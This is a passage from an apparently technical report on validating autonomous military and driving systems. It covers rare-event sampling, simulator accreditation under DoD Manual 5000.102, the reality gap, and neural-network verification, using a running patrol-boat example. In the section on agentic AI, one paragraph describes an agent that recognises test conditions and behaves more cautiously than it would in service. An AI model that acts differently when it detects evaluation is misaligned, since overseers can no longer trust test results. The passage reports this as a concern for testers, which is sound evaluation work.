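But a poor choice of q can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose low sun also blinds the boat's camera in 1 in 100 missions, and the boat collides in a tenth of those. The true collision rate is then about 1 in 670. Testers who know only about the fog might put fog with jamming into 99% of their 1,000 runs. There is about a 99% chance that none of the other 10 runs ends in a collision, and the testers then report a rate of about 1 in 2,000 with a small margin of error. If one of the 10 does end in a collision, its weight of 99.5 raises the estimate to about 1 in 10.

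*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) recommends importance sampling for safety work because its estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions. The estimate here is also unbiased, but the testers do the exercise only once, and they will almost always get an answer that is too low. To avoid this, q has to cover every important way of failing. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* notes that efficient estimation often needs a q with several peaks, whereas a search for one failure can settle on a single peak.

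Long missions make it even harder to choose q. Each random step has a weight, and a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If each of 1,000 steps has a weight of 1.01, the run has a weight of about 21,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets q depend on the state of the simulation at each step. q could then make a kayak's sudden turn more likely only when the boat is close enough for the turn to matter. Their method was more accurate than the alternatives they tried on four test systems.

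### Five levels of 1,000 runs

Subset simulation splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of 1 in 100,000 is the product of five probabilities of 0.1, each of which testers can measure with a modest number of runs.

They start with 1,000 random missions and keep the 100 in which the boat passed closest to another vessel, say within 80 metres. From these, they generate 1,000 missions that all include a pass within 80 metres, and again keep the closest 100, say within 35 metres. They repeat this until the fifth set of missions, in which one-tenth end in a collision. The collision probability is the product of the five fractions, each one-tenth, which is 1 in 100,000. Extreme value theory also uses near misses, but it estimates the probability of a collision by extending a curve fitted to them, whereas subset simulation simulates the collisions themselves.

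If all the runs are independent, the squared relative error at each level is (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The total over five levels is 0.045, and its square root gives a relative error of about 21%. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million runs to reach the same error, compared with about 5,000 here.

In practice the error is larger, because the runs after the first level aren't independent. To make new missions that come within 80 metres, the program takes one of the 100 it kept and slightly changes the waves, the fog or the kayak's path. It adds the new mission to the set if the boat still passes within 80 metres, and otherwise counts the old one again. The resulting 1,000 missions include many near-copies and some exact repeats, so they contain less information than 1,000 independent missions would.

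| Value of each run after the first level | Relative error | Plain runs for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| A full independent run | 21% | 2.2 million |
| One-third of an independent run | 34% | 855,000 |
| One-tenth of an independent run | 61% | 271,000 |

Errors can also carry over from one level to the next, since every later mission descends from the 100 that survived the first level. If the errors at all five levels pushed the estimate in the same direction, the total error would be about 47%, even if the runs within each level were independent. Testers can repeat the procedure several times from new random missions and see how much the estimates differ. This gives a more realistic margin of error than the formula does, and 20 repetitions would still take only about 100,000 runs.

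Repeating the search doesn't help if every attempt misses the same kind of failure. Suppose some collisions happen because the neural network never detects the kayak. In most missions with this fault, the kayak is 200 metres off the boat's course, so the program discards them at the first level. It keeps the missions in which the boat turned a little late, so all its later runs explore late turns. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling for systems with several separate failure regions. It also warns that too few runs at each level can make the estimate substantially wrong.

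### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

Researchers have since applied these methods to complete driving systems. In 2018, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used adaptive importance sampling to test one in simulation, including the neural networks that interpreted its camera images.

Feng and colleagues (2023, Nature) trained simulated cars to test an automated car by driving around it. Most moments of driving contain no danger, so an algorithm trained on all of them learns very little about crashes. The researchers therefore trained theirs only on the safety-critical moments. The simulated cars drove normally most of the time and learned when a dangerous move, such as a sudden cut-in, would be most informative. Importance weights then corrected the results for the extra danger. The researchers also tried the method with a real automated car on test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic.

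They claimed this made testing a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. Gains of that size are plausible, since importance sampling reduced the testing needed by a factor of about 100 even in the patrol-boat example, where collisions weren't especially rare. But the figure compares the method with plain sampling in the same traffic model. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, both methods will give the same wrong crash rate.

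*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that mixes real and virtual vehicles around the car being tested. When the car copes well, an algorithm in the cloud makes the other vehicles more aggressive. In the platform's trials, this reduced the time to collision, making the encounters more dangerous. This helps testers find the car's limits, but they can't calculate a crash rate from the results unless they also know how often human drivers behave that aggressively.

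Generative models can also produce the scenarios. A model trained on recorded traffic learns how vehicles usually move and can generate new, similar movements. Rempe (2022), in *Generating Useful Accident Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, searched through such movements for ones that made the tested planner crash. Staying within the model keeps the other cars from doing things that no driver would do. A second search then checked whether the tested car could have avoided the crash, so that engineers didn't waste time on crashes that were unavoidable. For the patrol boat, the same approach would need long recordings of how ferries and kayaks move in the strait. The model would be least reliable for rare manoeuvres, because the recordings would contain few of them.

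### Failures that aren't the system's fault

The number of crashes that a search finds can be very misleading, because other vehicles may have caused many of them. Li and colleagues collected follow-up studies that checked who was at fault. Other vehicles caused 151 of the 192 crashes generated by AV-Fuzzer, a well-known tool. They also caused all 1,109 crashes generated by a method that started the surrounding cars at random and kept them at constant speed, but only 10 of the 31 generated by a third tool.

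Li and colleagues call it false rejection when a test fails a car for something it couldn't have prevented. They also describe false acceptance, in which a car passes a test that is too easy to be informative. For example, if a car reaches a green light at a speed that lets it pass without slowing, testers can't tell whether it noticed the light. The patrol boat could likewise pass a test in which the kayak would have drifted clear anyway.

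Testers can prevent false rejection by checking that a safe response existed, as Rempe does, but Li and colleagues warn that finding one can be as hard as designing the autopilot. They prefer simple scenarios in which the tested car has to give way and everyone else obeys the traffic rules, so that any collision is the tested car's fault. This makes the verdicts much clearer but leaves out other people's mistakes. A patrol boat has to cope with paddlers who don't know the rules, so its testers would also need scenarios in which other people break them.

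Searches also tend to return the same failure many times. The 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X came from 10 of the 2,700 starting positions. Lee and colleagues sorted their two-aircraft results by hand, while Rempe's method groups crashes automatically by type of collision. Grouping shows engineers how many different problems the search found, but it can't reveal problems the search never reached. If the patrol boat's most likely collision happens when its camera misses a kayak, adaptive stress testing may keep finding that collision, and may not find those caused by a weak satellite signal until someone fixes the camera.

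A search can't find a failure whose cause is missing from the disturbance model. In the ACAS X tests, the simulated radar had no noise and pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly after a fixed delay, so the search couldn't find near collisions caused by radar noise or by a pilot ignoring an instruction. The model also overestimated the already small probability of sudden manoeuvres into another aircraft's path, because it left out the early alerts that tell pilots about nearby traffic. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* proposes learning the probabilities of sensor errors from data. This should help with common errors, but it needs far more data for errors that occur once in 10,000 hours.

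For these reasons, testers can't apply the zero-failure rule to a guided search. If 2,995 guided runs end without a collision, no formula can convert that result into a bound on the failure rate, although it may persuade an engineer who knows that the search is good. Testers can check how good the search is by planting a few faults in a copy of the boat's software and counting how many it finds. If it misses half of them, then finding nothing in the real software is only weak evidence that the software has no faults.

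### When the disturbance is an enemy

Adaptive stress testing, importance sampling and subset simulation all require the probability of each disturbance, p(x). Testers can estimate it for fog from weather records, but no records can give them the probability that an enemy will use jamming. Without p(x), the logarithms in the stress-testing score and the weights in importance sampling are undefined. If testers assume that jamming occurs in 1 in 200 missions, the final collision rate will look precise but depend on a guess.

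Testers can still search for the worst thing an enemy could do within stated limits. *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety* (2020) describes a hostile test car that plans around a prediction of what the other car will do, and can switch to planning for the worst case. In one simulated run, it switched after about 10 seconds and caused a collision 2.1 seconds later. In another, it kept blocking a cautious car. An enemy could use a few fishing boats to block the patrol boat in the same way, stopping its mission without touching it.

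For the boat, testers might limit the enemy to two jammers of a certain power and three small craft, and search for the combination of tactics that causes the most collisions. The weather is still random, so each tactic a has its own collision rate, and the testers report the highest:

worst-case rate = max over a of P(collision | a)

Suppose the boat collides in 1 in 10,000 missions without jamming, 1 in 10 when the enemy jams it in fog, and 1 in 3 when a false satellite signal leads it towards a busy ferry berth. The worst-case rate is 1 in 3. Importance sampling and subset simulation are still useful because they can estimate the collision rate for each tactic separately.

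Picking the highest of many estimated collision rates exaggerates the risk a little. If testers try 100 tactics with 1,000 runs each, and every tactic causes a collision in 1% of missions, the most successful will probably appear to cause one in about 1.8% by luck. They can correct this by running that tactic again with new random numbers. Missing a tactic altogether is much more serious, because the search only shows that an enemy could do at least this much damage to the simulated boat, and a cleverer enemy might do more.

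Testers could also rank attacks by their cost to the enemy. Commanders should expect to face the cheapest successful attack if it needs only a 50-dollar transmitter, but they may accept the risk if it needs a satellite. After engineers defend the system against that attack, testers can search again and record how long it takes to find the next one. This would roughly measure how fast an adversary finds new ways to exploit the system, as Porter and colleagues recommended.

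Li and colleagues' distinction between fair and unfair tests also needs to change for wartime. If a speedboat rams the patrol boat at 50 knots, nobody would blame the steering software, but the commander has still lost the boat. Testers should keep such cases and report them separately from steering errors, since the remedy may be an escort or a different route. An enemy who captures one of the boats can also search its software for failures in the same way.

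## Whether simulated results hold in the real world

Suppose importance sampling puts the patrol boat's collision rate at 1 in 20,000 missions. That estimate is for a simulated boat among simulated kayaks, and the real boat may collide more or less often. Engineers call the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the real world the reality gap.

The gap can mislead testers in either direction. If the simulated fog is too thin, the boat detects kayaks that it would miss at sea, and a boat that passes the test could still kill a paddler. If simulated waves produce radar clutter that real waves don't, the simulated boat swerves to avoid nothing, and engineers waste weeks and money on a fault that the real boat doesn't have. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, calls the first error false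 confidence and the second a false alarm.

### Accrediting a simulator for one use

A simulator that is accurate for one purpose can be useless for another, so officials accredit it only for a stated use. Department of Defense Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets the American rules for this accreditation in operational testing. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers any simulation whose results stand in for required live data. In May 2025 the department published practical advice in its *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), including a nine-step procedure from the Institute for Defense Analyses.

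For the patrol boat, testers would first write down the simulator's intended use, such as estimating how close the boat passes to kayaks when visibility is between 500 metres and 2 kilometres. They would choose what to measure (the closest distance), list the factors likely to affect it (visibility, waves, jamming), and set an acceptance criterion, perhaps that the simulated average must lie within 10 metres of the live one. Next they would work out how many live runs they need. Engineers would then improve the simulator over several rounds of live trials and verify that the final version computes what its designers intended. Finally, analysts would compare its results with live data, and officials would decide whether the simulator was good enough for its intended use.

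Manual 5000.102 tells test agencies to set the criteria at the start, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result. The operational test agency makes the accreditation decision, while the simulation's own manager plans its verification and validation. That plan must list any conditions that testers won't vary but that could significantly change the results. On programmes that the Pentagon's test office oversees, the simulator must be accredited before testers start the runs that count towards the evaluation, unless the office grants a waiver.

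An accredited simulator can still have faults; the F-35's had 65 known deficiencies. Accreditation also applies only to a specific use. If a second programme wants to use the boat's simulator to estimate fuel consumption, it needs a new accreditation, although, according to the simulation guidebook, records of the earlier work can shorten the process.

### When too few live runs help a bad simulator

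Analysts often compare simulated and live results with a hypothesis test, which assumes there is no difference unless the data strongly contradict that assumption. When live data are scarce, the test is more likely to miss a real difference between the simulator and the real world.

Suppose the simulator's average distance is wrong by 10 metres, and real distances have a standard deviation of 15 metres. With eight live runs, the standard error of the live average is 15 / √8, or 5.3 metres. A test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the error only about 47% of the time. With 32 live runs, it would detect the error about 96% of the time. A programme office that does less live testing is therefore more likely to get a faulty simulator accepted.

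Manual 5000.102 guards against this by requiring an advance statistical analysis of how many trials are enough. The simulation guidebook adds that a hypothesis test should guide the accreditation decision but not settle it. Testers could go further and require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie within 10 metres of zero. With eight live runs, the interval extends 10.4 metres on each side of the measured difference, so even a perfect simulator would fail. With 32 runs, it extends 5.2 metres, and the simulator passes if the measured difference is less than 4.8 metres. This rule would give a programme office with a good simulator a reason to do more live testing.

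A simulator can also match the average distance and still be badly wrong about close passes. Suppose live and simulated distances both average 55 metres, but the live ones have a standard deviation of 15 metres and the simulated ones only 5. If both follow a bell curve, the real boat comes within 20 metres of a kayak in about 1 run out of 100, while the simulated boat practically never does. The guidebook therefore recommends that analysts compare the spread and shape of the results as well as the averages.

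### Recording the forecast before the trial

In a model-test-model cycle, engineers use the simulator to forecast the result of a live trial, record the forecast, run the trial and score the forecast against the result. They then correct the simulator and start again. Recording the forecast first prevents them from adjusting the simulator to fit the result and then presenting the match as a successful forecast.

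For example, engineers might forecast how often the boat will pass within 50 metres of a dummy kayak. They expect this in 10% of clear runs and 40% of foggy ones:

| Conditions | Live runs | Close passes forecast | Close passes observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Foggy | 20 | 8 | 14 |

If the forecast of 40% were right, 20 independent foggy runs would produce 14 or more close passes less than 1% of the time. The simulator therefore understates the danger in fog. It is poorly calibrated there, meaning that its forecasts don't match how often events happen. However, it discriminates between the conditions, correctly forecasting more close passes in fog than in clear weather. The simulation guidebook covers methods for checking both properties when the live result is a yes or no.

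The engineers might now thicken the simulated fog until the simulator also produces 14 close passes. The match would prove very little, because they chose the thickness to get it. Manual 5000.102 forbids validating a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it. The engineers would need to make a new forecast and test it in new runs in fog.

Collisions are too rare in such small trials to be worth forecasting. Testers learn more from quantities they can measure on every run, such as the distance at which the camera first detects the dummy, the delay before the boat turns and the radius of the turn. These measurements can also expose errors that cancel out. If the simulated camera detects the dummy 30 metres too early and the simulated boat travels 30 metres too far before turning, the simulated closest distance may still match the real one.

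Engineers can start the cycle before they have a complete boat. The manual recommends a building-block approach, in which they compare the simulation with live data on single components first, then on larger assemblies and finally on the whole system. They might check the simulated radar against a real one on a pier while the hull is still under construction. They would also need to repeat some checks whenever they retrain the neural network, because the new version may be sensitive to a flaw in the simulated images that didn't affect the old one.

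### Beyond the validation domain

The validation domain is the set of conditions in which testers have compared a simulation with real data. For the patrol boat, it might include visibility down to 500 metres, because the fog was never thicker during the live trials. Users can still run the simulation at 400 metres, and the result will look just as precise as the others.

Suppose that in every live trial, the camera detected the kayak at a distance equal to about 55% of the visibility. One team's simulator applies this rule in all conditions. Another team's applies it only down to a visibility of 450 metres, below which its network can no longer recognise such a faint outline and detection gets much worse. At a visibility of 400 metres, the first simulator predicts detection at 220 metres and the second at 150 metres. The boat needs 200 metres to stop, so it avoids the kayak in the first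 simulator and hits it in the second. Both simulators fit the live data equally well, and no number of further trials at visibilities of 500 metres or more would show which is right.

Testers want simulations to forecast how a system will perform in thick fog, under heavy jamming or with damaged sensors because they have few live trials in those conditions. The central difficulty is that the shortage of trials also makes the forecasts hard to check.

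The validation domain can also be much smaller than it appears. Suppose testers have validated the simulator in four of the five grades of each of the boat's fifteen factors. They have covered 80% of the grades, but only about 3.5% of the possible combinations (0.8 to the power of 15) consist entirely of tested grades. The share of actual missions inside the domain would be higher, since the missing grades are probably the rarest. But even 3.5% is an overestimate of the combinations covered, since it includes fog with jamming even if testers have only tried each of them separately.

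Manual 5000.102 tells planners to collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation. Where they must extrapolate, they can sometimes use a physical law, provided they understand the simulation's limits and quantify the uncertainty. For example, fog dims light in a fairly predictable way, so engineers can use pictures of a kayak taken at a visibility of 500 metres to estimate how it would look at 400. They can then run an autonomous boat's actual network on the simulated picture. The result is still uncertain because the network may react to some detail of real fog that the simulated picture lacks.

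Engineers can also validate the parts separately and then check the connections between them. They could test the camera in a chamber with artificial fog, the hull in rough water and the satellite receiver in a laboratory with a jammer. Lambertenghi and colleagues found three studies that used such chambers, which can produce rain, fog or spray. These tests give engineers real data on conditions they might otherwise wait months for. But a fog chamber is small, and testing the camera alone won't show what happens when the satellite receiver fails at the same time.

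If testers have no live data for some conditions, the manual suggests sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed simulation, or expert review. In a sensitivity analysis, engineers vary an uncertain assumption and see how much the result changes. For the boat in fog, they could report that when visibility is 400 metres, detection might happen anywhere between 150 and 220 metres. Reporting this range is more honest than giving a single figure, and the programme office can use it to decide which live trial to pay for next. The manual also recognises that missing live data may prevent accreditation for some conditions.

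Outsiders will rarely learn the limits of a military simulator's validation domain. The manual requires officials to protect any report that reveals a weakness an adversary could exploit, and a list of conditions for which nobody has validated the simulator could well reveal such a weakness.

### What a million clean runs leave out

More simulated runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. Manual 5000.102 distinguishes this from systematic uncertainty, which comes from constant but unknown errors and doesn't shrink as the number of samples grows. The simulation guidebook similarly describes "knowledge" uncertainty, which is caused by missing information, such as when there is little intelligence about a foreign weapon. Testers can reduce this kind of uncertainty by collecting data in new conditions, but not by repeating the same simulation.

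A million clean simulated missions limit the collision rate to about 3 in a million, but only for conditions that the simulator contains. Suppose that 1 real mission in 1,000 includes something the simulator lacks, such as a drifting fishing net that disables the rudder. The total risk is then no higher than:

total risk = (1 − u) × s + u × h

Here u is the share of missions that include something missing from the simulator, h is the chance of a collision in those missions, and s is the upper limit from the simulated runs. The formula assumes the simulator is accurate for all other missions. If testers know nothing about h, it could be as high as 1, so the total risk could be slightly more than 1 in 1,000.

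| Clean simulated missions | Upper limit from simulation | Total risk still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.1003% |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | 0.1000003% |

After 30,000 missions, even an unlimited number of further runs would lower the possible total by less than a tenth, so the testers would do better to spend the money looking for what the simulator lacks.

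Testers can often find an event that is missing from the simulator before it causes a collision. If glare from low sun occurs in 1 out of 100 missions at sea, and the boat hits something in 1 out of 100 missions with glare, then 300 missions will probably include glare but have only a 3% chance of including a collision caused by it. Testers can discover that glare is missing by comparing every live mission with the simulator's list of possible events, and then add it. They would probably learn nothing from the same 300 missions if they recorded only whether the boat collided.

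Errors in conditions the simulator includes also raise the total risk. If simulated fog is thinner than real fog, and the real boat is therefore 50 times as likely to collide as the simulated one, a limit of 3 in a million becomes 150 in a million.

A second simulator can help mainly when its results differ from those of the first. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite research in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. When that happens, at least one simulator must be wrong. If two simulators give the same result, both may still have left out the same hazard, such as a fishing net. Teams often use the same textbooks, weather records and software libraries, so their simulators can easily share a mistake.

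Manual 5000.102 requires validation reports to include a numerical estimate of systematic uncertainty, even where there may be no live data for comparison. The estimate can be a rough, educated guess, but requiring one at least makes the problem harder to ignore. If "1 mission in 1,000" is a guess, officials need to see it separately from the limit of 3 in a million, because adding the two could make the total look like a measurement.

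### The same scenario in simulation and on the track

The most direct way to measure the reality gap is to run the same scenarios in simulation and in the world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a real autonomous vehicle at an industrial testing facility. They specified scenarios and safety requirements mathematically, used an algorithm to generate simulated test cases, and selected some to run on the track. They concluded that simulation can be effective at identifying cases worth running on the track, and that testers can evaluate the gap systematically. The experiment is good evidence for using simulation to choose live trials, but it doesn't show that simulation can replace them.

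A more recent paper, *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), tested software that interprets camera images of a car's interior. The researchers recreated some computer-generated scenes in a real vehicle and ran the software on the resulting 53 pairs of simulated and real images. On 89% of the features they compared, the software was either right about both images or wrong about both. The researchers consider simulation reliable for early-stage validation. That seems reasonable for a car's interior, which is much easier to reproduce than a foggy strait.

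A high agreement rate can still hide the failures that matter most. In this invented example, testers run 100 patrol-boat scenarios both in simulation and at sea:

| Result in simulation | Passes at sea | Fails at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 87 | 8 |
| Fails | 3 | 2 |

The simulated and real results agreed in 89 of the 100 scenarios, but the simulation missed eight of the ten real failures. Predicting that the boat would pass every time would have matched the real results in 90 scenarios. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish all four numbers in future experiments, and to report routine scenarios separately from those close to the line between passing and failing.

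If testers repeat at sea only the scenarios that the boat failed in simulation, they can count false alarms but can't discover failures that the simulation missed. To find those, they also need to run some scenarios that the boat passed. If few of these would end in failure at sea, finding one could take thousands of live runs, which simulation was supposed to avoid. Paired experiments are therefore better at finding a simulator's common errors than its rare ones.

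### How much of the evidence compares outcomes

Many studies compare simulated and real driving, but few measure safety outcomes. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey, 132 made direct or matched comparisons between simulation and reality. Only 34 measured outcomes such as collisions or near misses, and only 8 reported how often the vehicle passed, failed or had to hand over control. In 80% of the studies, the researchers reported no public code, data or other material, which makes their results harder to check.

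Many of the studies concern sensors. Of these, 56 focus on cameras, 23 on lidar (which measures distance with laser light), only 10 on radar, and 16 on combinations of sensors. The shortage of radar studies matters for the patrol boat, which depends on radar when its camera can't see through fog. The survey also covers only road vehicles, so it offers little help to a navy that wants to know whether simulated sonar echoes are realistic enough to test a crewless submarine.

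A realistic image doesn't guarantee a realistic test. Engineers might make simulated water indistinguishable from a photograph without changing how the boat behaves, while a delay of a tenth of a second in the simulated camera could decide whether the boat stops in time. To find out which errors matter, researchers would have to trace each one from the sensor data through the vehicle's behaviour to the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues grouped the measurements into sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only three of the 235 studies used measurements from all four groups, and even those didn't necessarily trace an error from one group to the next.

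Recorded sensor data have a similar limitation. Testers can play real video of a kayak to the boat's network and check whether the network detects it. But the recording stays the same whatever the boat does, so it can't show how the view would change if the boat turned. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different inputs caused failures in tests on fixed recordings than in tests of the complete, moving system.

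The public evidence from military vehicles is less systematic. DARPA did not report how often the X-62A's simulated and real flights agreed, and the five pairs of underwater missions at the Keyport range are far too few to show how often such forecasts are correct.

### Choosing between two versions

Developers comparing two versions of the boat's software may only need to know which is safer, not an accurate collision rate for each. A simulator can rank the versions correctly even if its numbers are inaccurate. For example, if it adds 8 metres to every passing distance, two versions that average 60 and 50 metres at sea will average 68 and 58 in simulation, and the better version will still come first.

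The versions' ranking can change in the real world if the simulator's errors affect them differently. For example, one version might rely mainly on the camera and the other on radar. If the simulated fog is too thin, the camera version might pass kayaks at 60 metres in simulation but at 35 metres in real fog, while the radar version passes them at 50 metres in both. The developers would wrongly pick the camera version, even though the simulator was accurate for the radar one.

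It isn't yet clear how often simulators rank driving systems correctly. Lambertenghi and colleagues still list finding out how realistic a simulator must be for engineers to choose the same version as they would from physical tests as a research objective. Until better evidence exists, a programme office should check the ranking by testing several versions both in simulation and at sea. Adding versions makes the check stronger, because a simulator has a 50% chance of ordering two correctly by luck but only a 1 in 120 chance of ordering five correctly.

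### Correcting a simulator that is wrong in a consistent way

Testers can sometimes use paired runs to correct a simulator's average. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a method called Sim2Val, which combines paired measurements with a statistical technique known as control variates. In its basic form, the technique works like this:

corrected average = L + β × (S − P)

L is the average result of the live runs, P is the average when testers simulate those same runs, and S is the average over a much larger number of simulated runs. The factor β depends on how strongly the live and simulated results are correlated.

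Suppose the boat passes kayaks at an average distance of 50 metres in 32 live runs. In simulations of the same 32 runs, the average is 58 metres, so the simulator is about 8 metres too optimistic. Over 100,000 simulated runs from the same operational profile, the average is 62 metres. This suggests that the 32 live runs happened to be slightly harder than usual. If β is 1, the corrected average is 50 + (62 − 58), or 54 metres.

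The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the live and simulated results. With a well-chosen β and a very large number of simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls to about 1 − ρ² of what it would be with live runs alone. The 32 live runs then give the same precision as about 168 live runs alone if the correlation is 0.9, but only about 43 if it is 0.5. A simulator with a consistent bias can therefore save a lot of live testing, while one whose errors vary unpredictably saves very little.

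The method can correct an average within the range of conditions that the live runs represent. But if none of the 32 runs combined fog with jamming, testers can't use them to measure the simulator's error under that combination. Claims about rare failures need a different argument. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real test results align. They call it a first step towards statistically defensible safety claims from simulation, which suggests that testers don't yet have an established method.

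### Agents that could recognise a test

The reality gap may be harder to measure for AI agents built on language models, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that test results for such agents may not carry over to service, because the agents can keep memories between sessions, choose their own sources of information and gain access to new tools. They base this on known properties of agents and published testing practices, not on trials. If an agent also recognised that it was being tested, for example because simulated messages always arrived exactly on the minute, it might act more cautiously than it would in service.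 Even a physically perfect simulation would then give the wrong forecast. Testers can add and remove such clues to see whether the agent's behaviour changes, but they can't rule out the effect of clues they haven't thought of.

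## Mathematical proof and monitors that act during operation

A live or simulated trial checks one case at a time, so trials can miss a failure that occurs between two cases that passed. A mathematical proof covers every case in a defined set at once. For example, a rule might set the boat's top speed in knots to one-tenth of the visibility in metres, up to a maximum of 30. Nobody could test every possible visibility, but the maximum proves that the rule never allows more than 30 knots, although it doesn't prove that 30 knots is safe.

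Engineers already use proofs to verify ordinary software. The Department of Defense guidebook describes model checking, in which a tool searches a finite model of the system for violations of a rule, and theorem proving, in which people use software to prove that a design meets its specification. Both are expensive and get harder as systems grow. Proofs about neural networks need specialised tools, but the principle is simple enough to work through by hand.

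### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a tiny network decides whether the patrol boat turns away from a kayak. Its first input, a, is how close the kayak is, from 0 at 500 metres to 1 at contact. Its second, b, is the kayak's angle from the bow, from 0 straight ahead to 1 at 90 degrees. The network computes:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

score = h₁ − h₂

The boat turns if the score is above zero. The "max" step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is called a ReLU and is very common in neural networks.

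Engineers want to prove that the boat turns for every kayak within 200 metres and 36 degrees of the bow. In the network's units, a runs from 0.6 to 1 and b from 0 to 0.4. A verification tool carries these ranges through the network:

| Quantity | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.2 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.4 |
| score | −0.2 | 1 |

The lower bound on the score is negative, so this step doesn't prove that the boat always turns. But the bound combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single kayak position produces both. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. Where h₂ is zero, the score equals h₁, which is at least 0.2. Where h₂ is positive, the score is (a − b) − (a + b − 1), which simplifies to 1 − 2b and is also at least 0.2. The score is positive in both cases, so the boat turns for all of the infinitely many positions in the range.

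If the engineers extend the range to 54 degrees, b can reach 0.6 and the proof fails. For a kayak at 100 metres and 54 degrees, h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.4 and the score is −0.2, so the boat holds its course. Engineers can confirm this counterexample by running the network on those two inputs.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2^300 cases, a 91-digit number. Practical tools avoid most of this work by using the bounds to show that many ReLUs can be in only one state, either on or off.

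### ACAS Xu and the 2026 competition

The best-known proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, the crewless-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system whose stress tests were described earlier. It originally looked up each manoeuvre in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

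Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a bad answer in a situation that was not simulated. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead checked ten properties mathematically. It proved that 42 networks never answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under specified conditions. For another property, the tool took almost 110 hours in total to produce proofs for 41 networks, and ran out of time on four more.

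One failed proof produced a counterexample where a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but people later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed with a strong tendency to repeat the previous advice. In that case the written property was wrong, so someone must validate the properties even when the check is mathematical.

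The proofs also cover only the advice. Katz and colleagues left to future work the task of showing that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other. Their tool used rounded arithmetic for speed, and they acknowledged that this kept them from guaranteeing its answers.

Verification tools have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47. A programme office that retrains a small network every month could repeat every proof within hours, while a new set of 2,995 sea trials would take most of a year at ten missions a day.

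The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and the winning tool proved all 18 queries about it. But those queries cover only slight changes to particular photographs, a much smaller set of inputs than everything a camera might see. The tool also proved 93 of 100 queries about whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. These movements are far smaller than those of a camera on a patrol boat, which moves by metres in a swell.

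Proofs for images are also far from complete, even for tiny changes. Engineers trained one of the competition's networks to resist changes of one step in 255 to each pixel value. The network labels about 42% of its test images correctly, but the winning tool could prove that the label is both correct and stable for only about 28% of all the test images.

Verification tools can themselves have faults. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The second-place tool gave none in the main track, and its developers generated its code with an AI coding assistant over two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs. A separate, simpler program could then check them, so engineers wouldn't have to trust the tool that found the proof.

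### Why "never hit a boat" has no formula for a camera

The ACAS Xu networks receive distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write "another aircraft is close and directly ahead" as a few ranges of numbers. A camera gives the patrol boat 921,600 numbers per picture. To prove that the boat never steers at a kayak, engineers would first have to define mathematically which combinations of those numbers show a kayak, in any light, from any angle and even half hidden by a wave. They use a neural network to recognise kayaks largely because they cannot write that definition.

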